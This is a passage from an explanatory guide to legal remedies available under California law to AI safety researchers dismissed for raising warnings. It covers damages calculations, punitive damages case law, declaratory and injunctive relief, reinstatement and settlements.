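| Civil penalty | Maximum under section 1102.5 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,698,000** |

The table includes no interest on the shares because it uses their price on the day of trial. If the jury used the price on each vesting date instead, Ruth could ask for interest from those dates. An expert might object to the discount on the future shares, since today's share price already reflects what investors expect. But at least one federal appeals court has sent an award back because the trial judge had not discounted the stock.

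Equity makes up about 80% of the total, so the share price affects the total more than anything else in the table. The next table shows the effect of a price change that occurs soon after the dismissal and lasts.

| Share price at trial | Equity | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,490,000 | $718,000 | $2,208,000 |
| $100 | $2,980,000 | $718,000 | $3,698,000 |
| $200 | $5,960,000 | $718,000 | $6,678,000 |

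If the court valued the shares at their price on the date of dismissal, Ruth would receive about $3.7 million in all three cases, before any interest on the shares. Using that date would favor the company if the price had since doubled, and Ruth if it had halved.

Options would make the result more extreme. Suppose that instead of the shares, Ruth had 75,000 unvested options with an exercise price of $60. They would also be worth $3 million at a share price of $100, if she could exercise them at once. They would be worth $10.5 million at $200 and nothing at $50.

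The company's best argument might be that Ruth would not have stayed for three years. If the jury decided that she would have left after one year, her total would fall to about $1.5 million, less than if the share price had halved. Ruth's lawyers could argue that the new job is inferior. If the judge agreed and followed *Villacorta*, her back pay would double to $800,000. A Dodd-Frank claim could also double her back pay, if she had told the SEC in time.

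### What she keeps after fees and tax

Employment lawyers often work for a share of the recovery. If Ruth agreed to pay 40% of the $3,698,000, her lawyers would take about $1.48 million and leave her with $2.22 million. Expert witness fees might also come out of her share.

Most of the rest is taxable as income, including lost pay, lost equity, and damages for distress that did not come from a physical injury. Federal law generally lets her deduct her lawyers' fees in a retaliation case, so she should not owe federal income tax on their share. At an assumed combined rate of 45%, she would pay about $1 million in tax and keep about $1.22 million, a third of the award.

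Tax accounts for less of her loss than this suggests, because she would have paid tax on her salary and shares if she had kept the job. The extra tax comes mainly from receiving several years' income at once, which can push more of it into the highest tax bracket. Some federal courts increase awards to offset this.

A fee award would considerably increase what she keeps. If the judge ordered the company to pay $1 million towards her legal fees, and her agreement gave the lawyers 40% of everything recovered, they would receive about $1.88 million and she would keep about $1.55 million after tax. Under some agreements the lawyers take the court's fee award or their percentage, whichever is larger, so the terms she signs at the start can change the amount she keeps by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

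### Comparison with real verdicts

Ruth's $3.7 million is more than juries awarded for losses in two well-known California whistleblower cases. Charles Erhart, the auditor who sued BofI, won $1.5 million. In 2017, Sanford Wadler, the former general counsel of the laboratory-equipment maker Bio-Rad, won $2.96 million for lost earnings, before doubling and punitive damages. Without her equity, Ruth would receive $718,000, less than half of Erhart's award.

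The assumption that Ruth would wait two years for a trial is also optimistic, since Erhart waited more than six years for his verdict. A delay that long would add interest to her award, and more back pay if she was still earning less than before, but she would have to live on her new salary in the meantime.

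## Punitive damages: when they are awarded and how large they can be

In 2017, Sanford Wadler won $2.96 million from Bio-Rad for lost earnings, little more than a quarter of his total award. The largest part was $5 million in punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish the defendant and discourage others. Ruth's hypothetical $3.7 million includes no punitive damages. To get them, she would have to prove more than retaliation, and a judge could still reduce the jury's award.

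### Malice, oppression or fraud

Under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, an employee must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company was guilty of at least one of three things:

- **Malice:** it meant to injure her, or it did something "despicable" in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety.
- **Oppression:** its despicable conduct put her through cruel and unjust hardship, in conscious disregard of her rights.
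- **Fraud:** it deliberately misrepresented or hid an important fact to deprive her of property or legal rights, or to injure her in some other way.

To get punitive damages, the employee has to meet the same "highly probable" standard that the company has to meet for its same-decision defence. If jurors think it 65% likely that Dana's manager maliciously retaliated against her, they can award her compensation but not punitive damages.

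Retaliation can also be illegal without being malicious. Suppose Dana's manager sees her email about the skipped test as just another complaint, doesn't know that the law protects it, and fires her because he is tired of complaints. A jury might not find that despicable. Dana would have a much stronger case for punitive damages if he told a colleague that she was right, added false claims of missed deadlines to her file, and said that firing her would keep the team quiet.

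### When a company answers for one manager

Under section 3294, a company can owe punitive damages for an employee's malice, even a manager's, only if an officer, director or "managing agent" was involved. That person must have committed the wrong, authorised it or ratified it (approved it afterwards), or must have known that the employee was unfit and kept them on in conscious disregard of others.

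In *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined the term "managing agent". Thomas White, an assistant manager at a convenience store, testified at a dismissed colleague's unemployment benefits hearing. On the way there, he took a soda without paying. Lorraine Salla, the zone manager, also testified, and she fired White later that day, saying it was for stealing the soda. White said she also told him he knew better than to do something like that against her. A jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

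The court held that a managing agent must have enough independent authority that their decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". The power to hire and fire is not enough on its own. If it were, companies would face punitive damages in most employment cases, because the wrongdoer nearly always has authority over the victim. Salla qualified because she managed eight stores and at least 65 employees largely on her own judgement, so White kept his award.

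Ten years later, the California Supreme Court explained in *Roby v. McKesson Corporation* (2009) that "corporate policy" meant formal policies affecting "a substantial portion of the company". A supervisor of four people in a workforce of more than 20,000 did not qualify as a managing agent. The law firm Horvitz & Levy pointed out that some appeal courts had accepted managers with less authority than *Roby* requires. It is also hard to see how Salla would have met this stricter standard. At an AI company, the leader of a six-person testing team would probably not be a managing agent, but an executive who decides which models the company may release probably would be.

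Kim would not need the managing-agent rule if Jimmy Ba was an officer or director of xAI when Ba dismissed him. The complaint calls Ba a co-founder and Kim's supervisor but does not say he held either office. Being a co-founder is not enough by itself, since some co-founders later run small research groups.

Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege that Ba resisted guardrails for Grok 4, the company's main product, which suggests he had real influence over policy. xAI could answer that, by Kim's own account, Musk gave Ba directives and once overruled him. That answer seems weak, because a managing agent needs substantial discretion but not final authority. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result in *White*, wrote that a company should not escape liability by issuing a good policy at the top while leaving lower managers free to ignore it.

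Kim could also argue that Musk ratified the dismissal by not answering his message that night. In *Roby*, the court accepted that a company could owe punitive damages because managers learned of a supervisor's harassment and did nothing. But Kim would have to show that Musk read the message and knew why Ba had acted. The complaint says Kim asked for his job back so that he could continue his safety work, but it does not say he told Musk that the dismissal was retaliation.

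### Which claims carry punitive damages

Section 3294 does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract, so Kim's lawyers ask for them on his first four claims but not on the fifth, which concerns the implied covenant in his contract. The fourth claim, for unfair competition, is unlikely to lead to punitive damages because the unfair competition statute provides for restitution and court orders rather than damages.

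A claim for dismissal in violation of public policy is the safest basis for punitive damages, and both White and Wadler relied on one. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, does not mention punitive damages. The employment lawyer Lurtz argues in *Punitive protection for whistleblowers* (2020) that they are available under it, but employers can cite *Brewer v. Premier Golf Properties* (2008) against this. According to California Employment Law Report's *Court holds that employer is not liable for punitive damages* (2008), the jury found malice only in the employer's breaches of the Labor Code and awarded $195,000 in punitive damages. The appeal court struck out the award. As Littler explains, the Labor Code's rules on pay stubs, minimum wages and breaks created new rights, and when a statute creates a new right, the remedies it lists are normally the only ones.

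An employee can reply that retaliatory dismissal was not a new wrong, because the courts had recognised it in *Tameny* in 1980, before the legislature passed section 1102.5. That reply would be weaker for an employee who was sidelined but not dismissed, since *Tameny* covers only dismissals. SB 53 is newer still, and no court appears to have decided whether it allows punitive damages.

Lawyers therefore usually add a public-policy claim to the statutory one. In *Casillas v. Central California Faculty Medical Group, Inc.*, an employee said the group had dismissed her for reporting possible violations of Medicare and respiratory-care rules. She won on two section 1102.5 claims and a public-policy claim, and the jury awarded her $131,200 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. The employer appealed. If an appeal court rejects the statutory claims in such a case, the public-policy claim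 can still support the whole award. But that claim requires more than proof that the employee's warning was a contributing factor in her dismissal. If she proves only that, she can recover punitive damages only if section 1102.5 allows them, which is unsettled.

Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank provides punitive damages, though New York's whistleblower law can.

### Limits on size

Section 3294 sets no maximum, but the US Constitution limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a jury punished an insurance company for its bad-faith handling of a claim against a customer. Proskauer's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003) records $145 million in punitive damages against $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award and said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. It also suggested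 that anything above four to one might be close to the limit, and that one to one might be the limit when compensation is substantial.

The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. Reprehensibility matters most, and it has five parts:

1. whether the harm was physical or only economic;
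2. whether the defendant disregarded other people's health or safety;
3. whether the victim was financially vulnerable;
4. whether the conduct was repeated;
5. whether it involved malice or deceit, or was an accident.

A safety researcher whose company fired her to suppress a warning about biological weapons could make a good argument that it disregarded other people's health or safety. She would have more trouble showing that she was financially vulnerable if she earned $400,000 a year. To show repetition, she would need evidence that the company had retaliated against others, since the Supreme Court held that unrelated misconduct does not count. The company would also point out that the civil penalty under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000.

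*Roby* shows how strictly a court can apply these factors. McKesson, a distributor of medical products, dismissed Charlene Roby after 25 years of employment because of absences, most of them related to her panic attacks. Her supervisor had called her "disgusting" and regularly humiliated her in front of colleagues. Roby lost her medical insurance and became suicidal. The jury awarded her $15 million in punitive damages against McKesson.

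The California Supreme Court reduced Roby's punitive award to $1,905,000, the same amount as her compensation after corrections. It put McKesson's conduct at the low end of what can justify punitive damages. The company had adopted one badly designed attendance policy and had once failed to act on a complaint, but had not set out to hurt her. The court also noted that $1.3 million of the compensation was for distress and might already reflect the jurors' anger. It later clarified, in a *Modification of Opinion*, that McKesson was liable for applying the rigid policy to Roby, not merely for adopting it.

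An AI company that dismissed a researcher under a strict confidentiality policy might try to present its conduct in the same way. That would be difficult if it had enforced the policy only because of her warning, since its misconduct would then be deliberate. But even a deliberate dismissal may be a single event. Severson describes a later wrongful-termination case in which the court also limited punitive damages to a one-to-one ratio with compensatory damages, partly because the misconduct had affected only one employee.

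Courts do allow higher ratios. In *Mazik v. GEICO*, another insurance case, the jury awarded $313,508 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $1 million (AALRR, 2019), about 3.2 times the compensation.

### The defendant's wealth

California juries consider the defendant's wealth when setting punitive damages, because an amount that would ruin a small business might make no difference to a large one. If the company asks, the judge must keep evidence of its finances from the jury until the jury has awarded actual damages and found malice, oppression or fraud, according to *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017). The employee must then supply that evidence. This is easier against Anthropic or SpaceX, which have had to publish accounts since they listed their shares in 2026, than against OpenAI.

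Kim asks for an amount that reflects the defendants' "ability to pay", and SpaceX is one of the defendants. But a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. In *Roby*, Justice Werdegar argued in dissent for a ratio of two to one, partly because McKesson had annual revenue of more than $30 billion. The majority replied that it had considered the company's wealth and that a ratio of one to one was enough to deter McKesson.

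### Wadler v. Bio-Rad

Wadler was Bio-Rad's general counsel, or top lawyer. In 2011, outside lawyers found evidence that the company's staff had paid bribes in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia, and found warning signs but no improper payments in China. The Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) describes what followed, taking the evidence in the light most favourable to Wadler because he had won at trial.

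In late 2012, Wadler obtained sales documents from China that a colleague thought showed bribery. He testified that he told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, who said he would do nothing. Wadler then found Chinese contracts with no anti-bribery terms and records of unexplained free products. On 8 February 2013, he sent a memo to the board's audit committee, bypassing senior managers because he thought they must have known.

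Schwartz learned of the memo on 20 February. Two days later, he told the head of human resources that Wadler had "been acting a little bizarre lately" and that he might put him on leave. By March he was "entirely frustrated" with Wadler, but thought he had to keep him until the company settled with the government over the earlier bribery. On 4 June, a second law firm reported finding no evidence of violations in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later.

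Bio-Rad told the jury that Wadler had performed badly, did not get along with management and had written the memo to protect his job. It relied heavily on a critical performance review. But *Catnip for Whistleblowers* (Ropes & Gray, 2019) reports that the file's metadata suggested the review dated from a month after he was fired. Schwartz said he had written it up from handwritten notes, which he had thrown away. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but a review that appears to have been backdated can persuade them of malice.

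On 6 February 2017 the jury found for Wadler on all three of his claims, under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California public policy. The punitive damages rested on the public-policy claim alone, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit affirms most of jury verdict*.

| Part of the award against Bio-Rad | 2017 | After the 2019 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $2.96 million | $2.96 million |
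| Doubling under Dodd-Frank | $2.96 million | Nothing |
| Punitive damages | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Total before interest** | **$10.92 million** | **$7.96 million** |

The Ninth Circuit overturned the doubling because the Supreme Court had since decided *Digital Realty*. Under that decision, Dodd-Frank did not protect Wadler because he had reported only inside the company, as the Ninth Circuit explained in a companion ruling, *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc.* The court also set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that the federal anti-bribery statute counted as an SEC rule. It left the trial judge to decide whether to hold a new trial on that claim.

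The public-policy verdict survived because it depended on Wadler's reasonable belief that Bio-Rad had broken the anti-bribery law, whether or not Sarbanes-Oxley protected his memo. If he had brought only the two federal claims, the appeal would have left him with no award and, at best, a second trial. The punitive damages he kept were about 1.7 times his compensation. Neither ruling discusses whether that ratio was constitutional.

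### What Ruth could receive

The table applies ratios of one to one and four to one to Ruth's hypothetical total, and to two variations on it.

| Ruth's position | Compensation | Total at one to one | Total at four to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equity | $718,000 | $1,436,000 | $3,590,000 |
| Shares at $100 | $3,698,000 | $7,396,000 | $18,490,000 |
| Shares at $200 | $6,678,000 | $13,356,000 | $33,390,000 |

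These totals are slightly too high because a court would exclude the $10,000 civil penalty, and perhaps the $40,000 of interest, when calculating punitive damages. Excluding both would reduce the punitive award in the middle row by $50,000 at a one-to-one ratio and by $200,000 at four to one.

A one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is the safer guess for Ruth, because her compensatory damages are substantial, she was well paid and the company dismissed her only once. She could argue for a higher ratio because her compensatory damages, unlike Roby's, include very little for distress, so they probably do not already contain an element of punishment. Clear proof that the company faked its reason for dismissing her would also help.

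At a ratio of four to one, the company would owe about $2.9 million in punitive damages if Ruth had no shares and $26.7 million if she had shares worth $200 each, even though its conduct is the same in every row.

### Do punitive damages deter?

Compensation alone may not discourage a rich company, because many employees who suffer retaliation never sue. Suppose a warning would delay a launch and cost the company $50 million, and only one in ten employees in Ruth's position would win. If the company had to pay each winner $3.7 million in compensation, retaliating would cost it $370,000 on average. Adding punitive damages of four times that compensation would raise the average to about $1.85 million, still far less than the cost of the delay. To make retaliation unprofitable, a court would have to award about $500 million, or 135 times Ruth's compensation.

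That is a good argument for larger awards, but it also shows how little the present awards can do. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a legal chapter that criticises the ratio rule, explains the Court's justification, which is that fairness requires notice of how severe a penalty may be. Such notice also lets a company budget for the penalty.

Others object that punitive damages are too rare and unpredictable to influence a manager's decision. Most disputes settle or go to arbitration, and jury awards are often reduced or overturned. Horvitz & Levy's *$4.8M punitive damages award reversed for lack of evidence* (2013) describes how Rite Aid got a punitive award reversed in *Martinez*, a disability case, because the evidence did not tie its corporate management to the wrongdoing. The case was back in the appeal court in 2021.

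But a small chance of a large award can still affect a settlement. If Ruth has a one-in-ten chance of $14.8 million in punitive damages, that adds nearly $1.5 million to the expected value of her claim, and California does not let the company's insurer pay punitive damages. The threat probably influences the company's lawyers more than the manager who is angry about a warning, because a public-policy dismissal claim can be brought only against the employer and he would not owe the award himself. After the 2019 appeal, no verdict remained in force against Schwartz personally, although he had decided to fire Wadler.

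## Declaratory judgments, injunctions and reinstatement

Money cannot easily replace some of what a dismissed researcher loses. If her company has told reporters that she mishandled sensitive information, she may want a court to find publicly that it actually fired her for giving a warning. She may also want to be free to discuss the model she tested, or to get her job back. California courts have remedies for all of this, but they are much more willing to decide what the two sides may do in the future than to rule on a past dismissal.

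### Who can ask for a declaration, and why

Anyone with an interest in a contract can ask a California court for a declaratory judgment under *Code of Civil Procedure section 1060* (Public.Law). So can anyone who wants to know her rights or duties towards another person, as long as the two have an "actual controversy". She can ask for a declaration alone or with other remedies, and the California Supreme Court has explained that she need not wait for anybody to break the contract. But under section 1061, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, a judge may refuse a declaration that is not "necessary or proper at the time".

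The federal Declaratory Judgment Act gives federal courts a similar power, also limited to actual controversies. The Act does not by itself get a case into federal court, so a Californian whose only dispute with her Californian employer is over the meaning of a severance agreement would normally have to sue in state court.

AI safety is a small field in which employers trust researchers with valuable secrets, so an accusation of leaking can damage a researcher's reputation at other laboratories. OpenAI has accused Korbak, Balesni and Wang of a breach of trust without publishing its evidence. A court's finding that the accusation was a pretext would probably help them more with future employers than a confidential payment would. The court might instead find that OpenAI was right, and that finding would also be public.

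### A wrong that is already over

The main obstacle to a declaratory judgment is that declaratory relief generally serves "to declare future rights, rather than to redress past wrongs". *Timothy Philips vs. Seizmic, Inc* (Long, 2022), a tentative ruling by a Los Angeles trial judge, quoted this rule in a dismissed worker's case. Someone who has already been wronged can usually sue for damages, and the verdict will show who was right.

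A past wrong can still justify a declaration if the same dispute is likely to recur. In *City of Gilroy v. Superior Court*, a legal-aid group had asked the city for body-camera footage of police clearing homeless encampments. The city refused some of the requests, and was later found to have destroyed the older footage under its one-year retention policy. An appeal court considered the dispute moot because the city had nothing more to hand over. Chief Justice Guerrero (2026), writing for a unanimous court, disagreed. The city was still recording footage and still took the same view of its duties, so a declaration would guide both sides on future requests. The ruling interpreted the state's public-records law, and Guerrero expressly left open whether section 1060 would have allowed the same declaration.

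Kim asks for a declaration that "the practices described in this complaint are unlawful". If he means his dismissal, he has a problem that the legal-aid group did not, because the group would keep asking for records, whereas Kim no longer works at xAI and will not be giving it more warnings as an employee. If he means the way xAI trains and releases Grok, those practices may well continue, but section 1060 concerns the parties' rights and duties towards each other. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, do not identify any right of his that depends on what Grok tells other people.

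xAI could also argue that a declaration would only repeat the jury's verdict. Kim's request for nominal damages seems a safer way to get a public finding, because a court can award them for a past breach. He would have a better case for a declaration if he and xAI still disagreed about, say, how many of his shares had vested and whether he could sell them.

### Harris v. Santa Monica

In discrimination cases, courts are more willing to make declarations about past dismissals because of the California Supreme Court's decision in *Harris v. Santa Monica* (2013). Wynona Harris was a probationary bus driver who had had two accidents that the city considered preventable, and had twice failed to give enough notice that she would miss the start of a shift. In May 2005 she told her supervisor she was pregnant. Four days later she gave him a doctor's note, and the same morning he received a list of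 probationary drivers who were not meeting the city's standards, including Harris. She worked her last day that week.

A jury awarded Harris $177,905, and the trial judge added $401,187 in legal fees. The California Supreme Court overturned the award and ordered further proceedings because the judge had refused to tell jurors about the same-decision defence. The same ruling let victims of discrimination seek a declaration, an injunction and legal fees even if that defence succeeds. The court reasoned that a declaration may "reaffirm the plaintiff's equal standing among her coworkers and community". Such a declaration would be at least as valuable to a researcher whose former colleagues think she is a leaker as it would be to Harris.

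In *Long*, the court relied on *Harris* to let the dismissed worker seek a declaration because he alleged disability discrimination. It also rejected his whistleblower claim because he had not identified any law that his employer broke by failing to tell staff about a colleague's COVID-19 infection, but it allowed him to amend the claim.

*Harris* does not extend to whistleblower claims under section 1102.5. Ververka, the administrator of the veterans' home, argued that it should. He pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly forbids any relief once the employer proves the defence, and that California's legislators knew about that Act but left those words out of section 1102.6. The California Court of Appeal found nothing in the legislative history to show that the omission was deliberate. It also noted that section 1102.6 applies to any "civil action", which includes a lawsuit for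 a declaration.

According to CDF Labor Law (2025), the trial judge refused to let Lampkin, the sheriff's deputy, add a request for a declaration or an injunction to his complaint. An employee who wants either should ask for it in the original complaint.

A public-policy dismissal claim may offer a way around *Ververka*. In *Davis v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2016), the trial judge adapted the jury instructions on such a claim to fit *Harris* (Justia, *Davis v. Farmers Ins. Exchange*). The appeal court approved, and Severson & Werson summarise its holding as applying *Harris*'s reasoning to public-policy claims. But Davis complained of age discrimination. If a safety researcher's public-policy claim rested on section 1102.5, her employer would argue that she could not use it to get a declaration unavailable under the statute itself. No court appears to have settled this.

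The question could matter to Kim. If jurors found that retaliation was a substantial reason for his dismissal, but that xAI would have dismissed him anyway, the most he could win might be a declaration and legal fees.

An employee who loses because of the same-decision defence can still get a public finding. In the Judicial Council of California's model verdict form, jurors answer separate questions on each element of the claim and on the defence. Ververka won nothing, but the jury's finding that his reports had contributed to his removal is public.

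### Contract clauses and planned disclosures

A declaration is much more useful to someone who has not yet spoken. Suppose Dana has signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. She tells her old company that she plans to publish an essay calling its latest model reckless, and its lawyer threatens to sue. She may owe damages if she publishes, but she may be giving up a right she still has if she doesn't. Section 1060 expressly covers questions about the "construction or validity" of a contract, so she can ask a judge to decide before she publishes.

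She could argue that the clause is void because it lacks California's required exception for unlawful acts, or that it is valid but does not cover her essay. Since 1927, California has given declaratory lawsuits priority for trial, though a plaintiff who also asks for money may have to persuade the judge that her case is urgent.

A declaration is more suitable for a disclosure whose legal status is doubtful, such as sending test results to an outside evaluator, than for a report to the authorities. Dana could ask a judge to confirm that she may send the results to the attorney general, but the law already protects such a report if she reasonably suspects a violation, and the lawsuit would reveal her plan to the company. To get a declaration, she would have to describe the documents and the recipient precisely, because judges do not rule on hypothetical questions. The company could respond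 by asking for an injunction against her.

A company may try to end such a lawsuit by promising not to enforce the clause. Guerrero discusses a 1976 case in which California's highway patrol, in the middle of a lawsuit, released its rules for handling complaints but still denied that it had to. The appeals court let the case continue because the patrol could change its mind. A former OpenAI employee with a mutual non-disparagement clause could argue that OpenAI might also change its mind about its 2024 pledge not to enforce such agreements. If OpenAI gave the employee a signed release, the court would have nothing left to decide.

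### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Since 2018, sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 of the Labor Code have let an employee who sues under section 1102.5 ask for a temporary injunction before trial. Ordinarily she would have to show that she was likely to win and that waiting would hurt her more than the order would hurt the company. Under these sections, as under SB 53, she only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing.

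An interim injunction might keep a researcher in her job or restore her access to the models she was testing. If a large block of her shares is due to vest in three weeks, staying employed could be worth more than several months' pay. But the company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, and an employer that accuses her of leaking will say it is acting on those grounds. California sets no deadline as short as Britain's seven days for seeking interim relief, though a judge may doubt that the matter is urgent if she waits six months.

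A permanent injunction is harder to get once an employee has left the company. The jury in *Davis* found that age had played a part in the dismissal, but also that Farmers would have dismissed Davis for other reasons. The appeal court refused to order the company not to discriminate in future because Davis no longer worked there, according to The UCL Practitioner's *UCL injunctive relief opinion from earlier this year* (2016). *Tentative Ruling* (Lui, 2022) quotes the underlying principle that an injunction "must seek to prevent harm, not to punish the wrongdoer". Someone who still works at the company and has lost projects or computing power for reporting a violation can point to continuing harm. Kim does not ask for an injunction.

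### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. An individual can sue under it only if she lost money or property because of the practice. She has four years to sue, longer than under section 1102.5. But she can get only an injunction or restitution, meaning the return of money or property in which she had an ownership interest.

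The leading case on restitution is *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003). Korea Supply expected a commission of more than $30 million if its client won a contract to sell radar to the South Korean military. It said a competitor had won the contract with bribes and sexual favours. The California Supreme Court held that Korea Supply could not use the Unfair Competition Law to claim the competitor's profits, because it had never owned that money and had only hoped to earn a commission.

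Under this rule, Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with 30,000 unvested shares, could recover unpaid salary for work she had already done. The rule would not cover the salary she lost after her dismissal, and probably not the unvested shares. It would fit much better if a company had taken back vested shares, which OpenAI's old equity documents gave it the power to do.

Kim's claim under this law therefore probably adds little money to his case, but it might help him recover legal fees. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight ask for the fees under section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets courts award them in lawsuits that bring a significant benefit to the public or a large group of people. A judge would more easily find such a benefit in a ruling that changed how xAI treats its staff than in a payment to one engineer.

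### Reinstatement

Section 98.6 of the Labor Code gives an employee dismissed for protected conduct a right to reinstatement and lost pay. Advocate's *This is not a race*, an article for employees' lawyers, lists actual damages and civil penalties alongside that section's remedies, so an employee who asks for her job back can still claim her other losses.

Few AI researchers are likely to return through reinstatement. A researcher reinstated to a six-person testing team would report to the manager who fired her and work beside colleagues who might have testified against her. She would need access to unreleased models from a company that says it no longer trusts her. A judge can order the company to restore her account, but can hardly make her colleagues show her their drafts or include her when they decide what to test. By the time of a trial, the company may have dissolved the team, and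 she may prefer her new job. If reinstated, she would still be an at-will employee.

These objections are weaker at a large company with several safety teams, or if the manager has left. Reinstatement also appeals to staff with equity because it could restart vesting and spare both sides an argument over the value of future shares. But a company can use an offer of reinstatement to limit what it owes. If it unconditionally offers an employee her old job and she refuses without good reason, it can argue that compensation for her lost pay should stop on that day.

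Kim does not specifically ask for reinstatement in his complaint, but his general request for any other "just and proper" relief could include it. By his account, most of the safety team is gone, so he would have to rebuild it if he were reinstated.

### Cases that end without a finding

Most employees who get anything from a retaliation claim get it through a settlement, which usually leaves no public finding. Murray, the UBS analyst, once won a jury verdict, but when he settled after 14 years, no finding that the bank had retaliated against him remained in force.

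Even governments struggle to keep track of settlements. The GAO compared the records of two federal offices that handle retaliation complaints from Department of Veterans Affairs staff. One office recorded handling 90 settlement agreements between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, but the other office's data included only 30 of them. AI companies do not have to publish a count of their private settlements.

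An arbitrator decides who was right, but normally in private. An employee who wins can ask a court to confirm the award, which usually puts it on the public record. If the company has already paid her in full, she may see little reason to go to court, and a confidentiality term may discourage her.

An employee who cares about the public record can negotiate for a public statement as part of a settlement. Dana might accept less than the $75,000 her company offers if it also agrees to state publicly that she did not leak anything. She could show that statement to her next employer, although it would not be a finding of retaliation.
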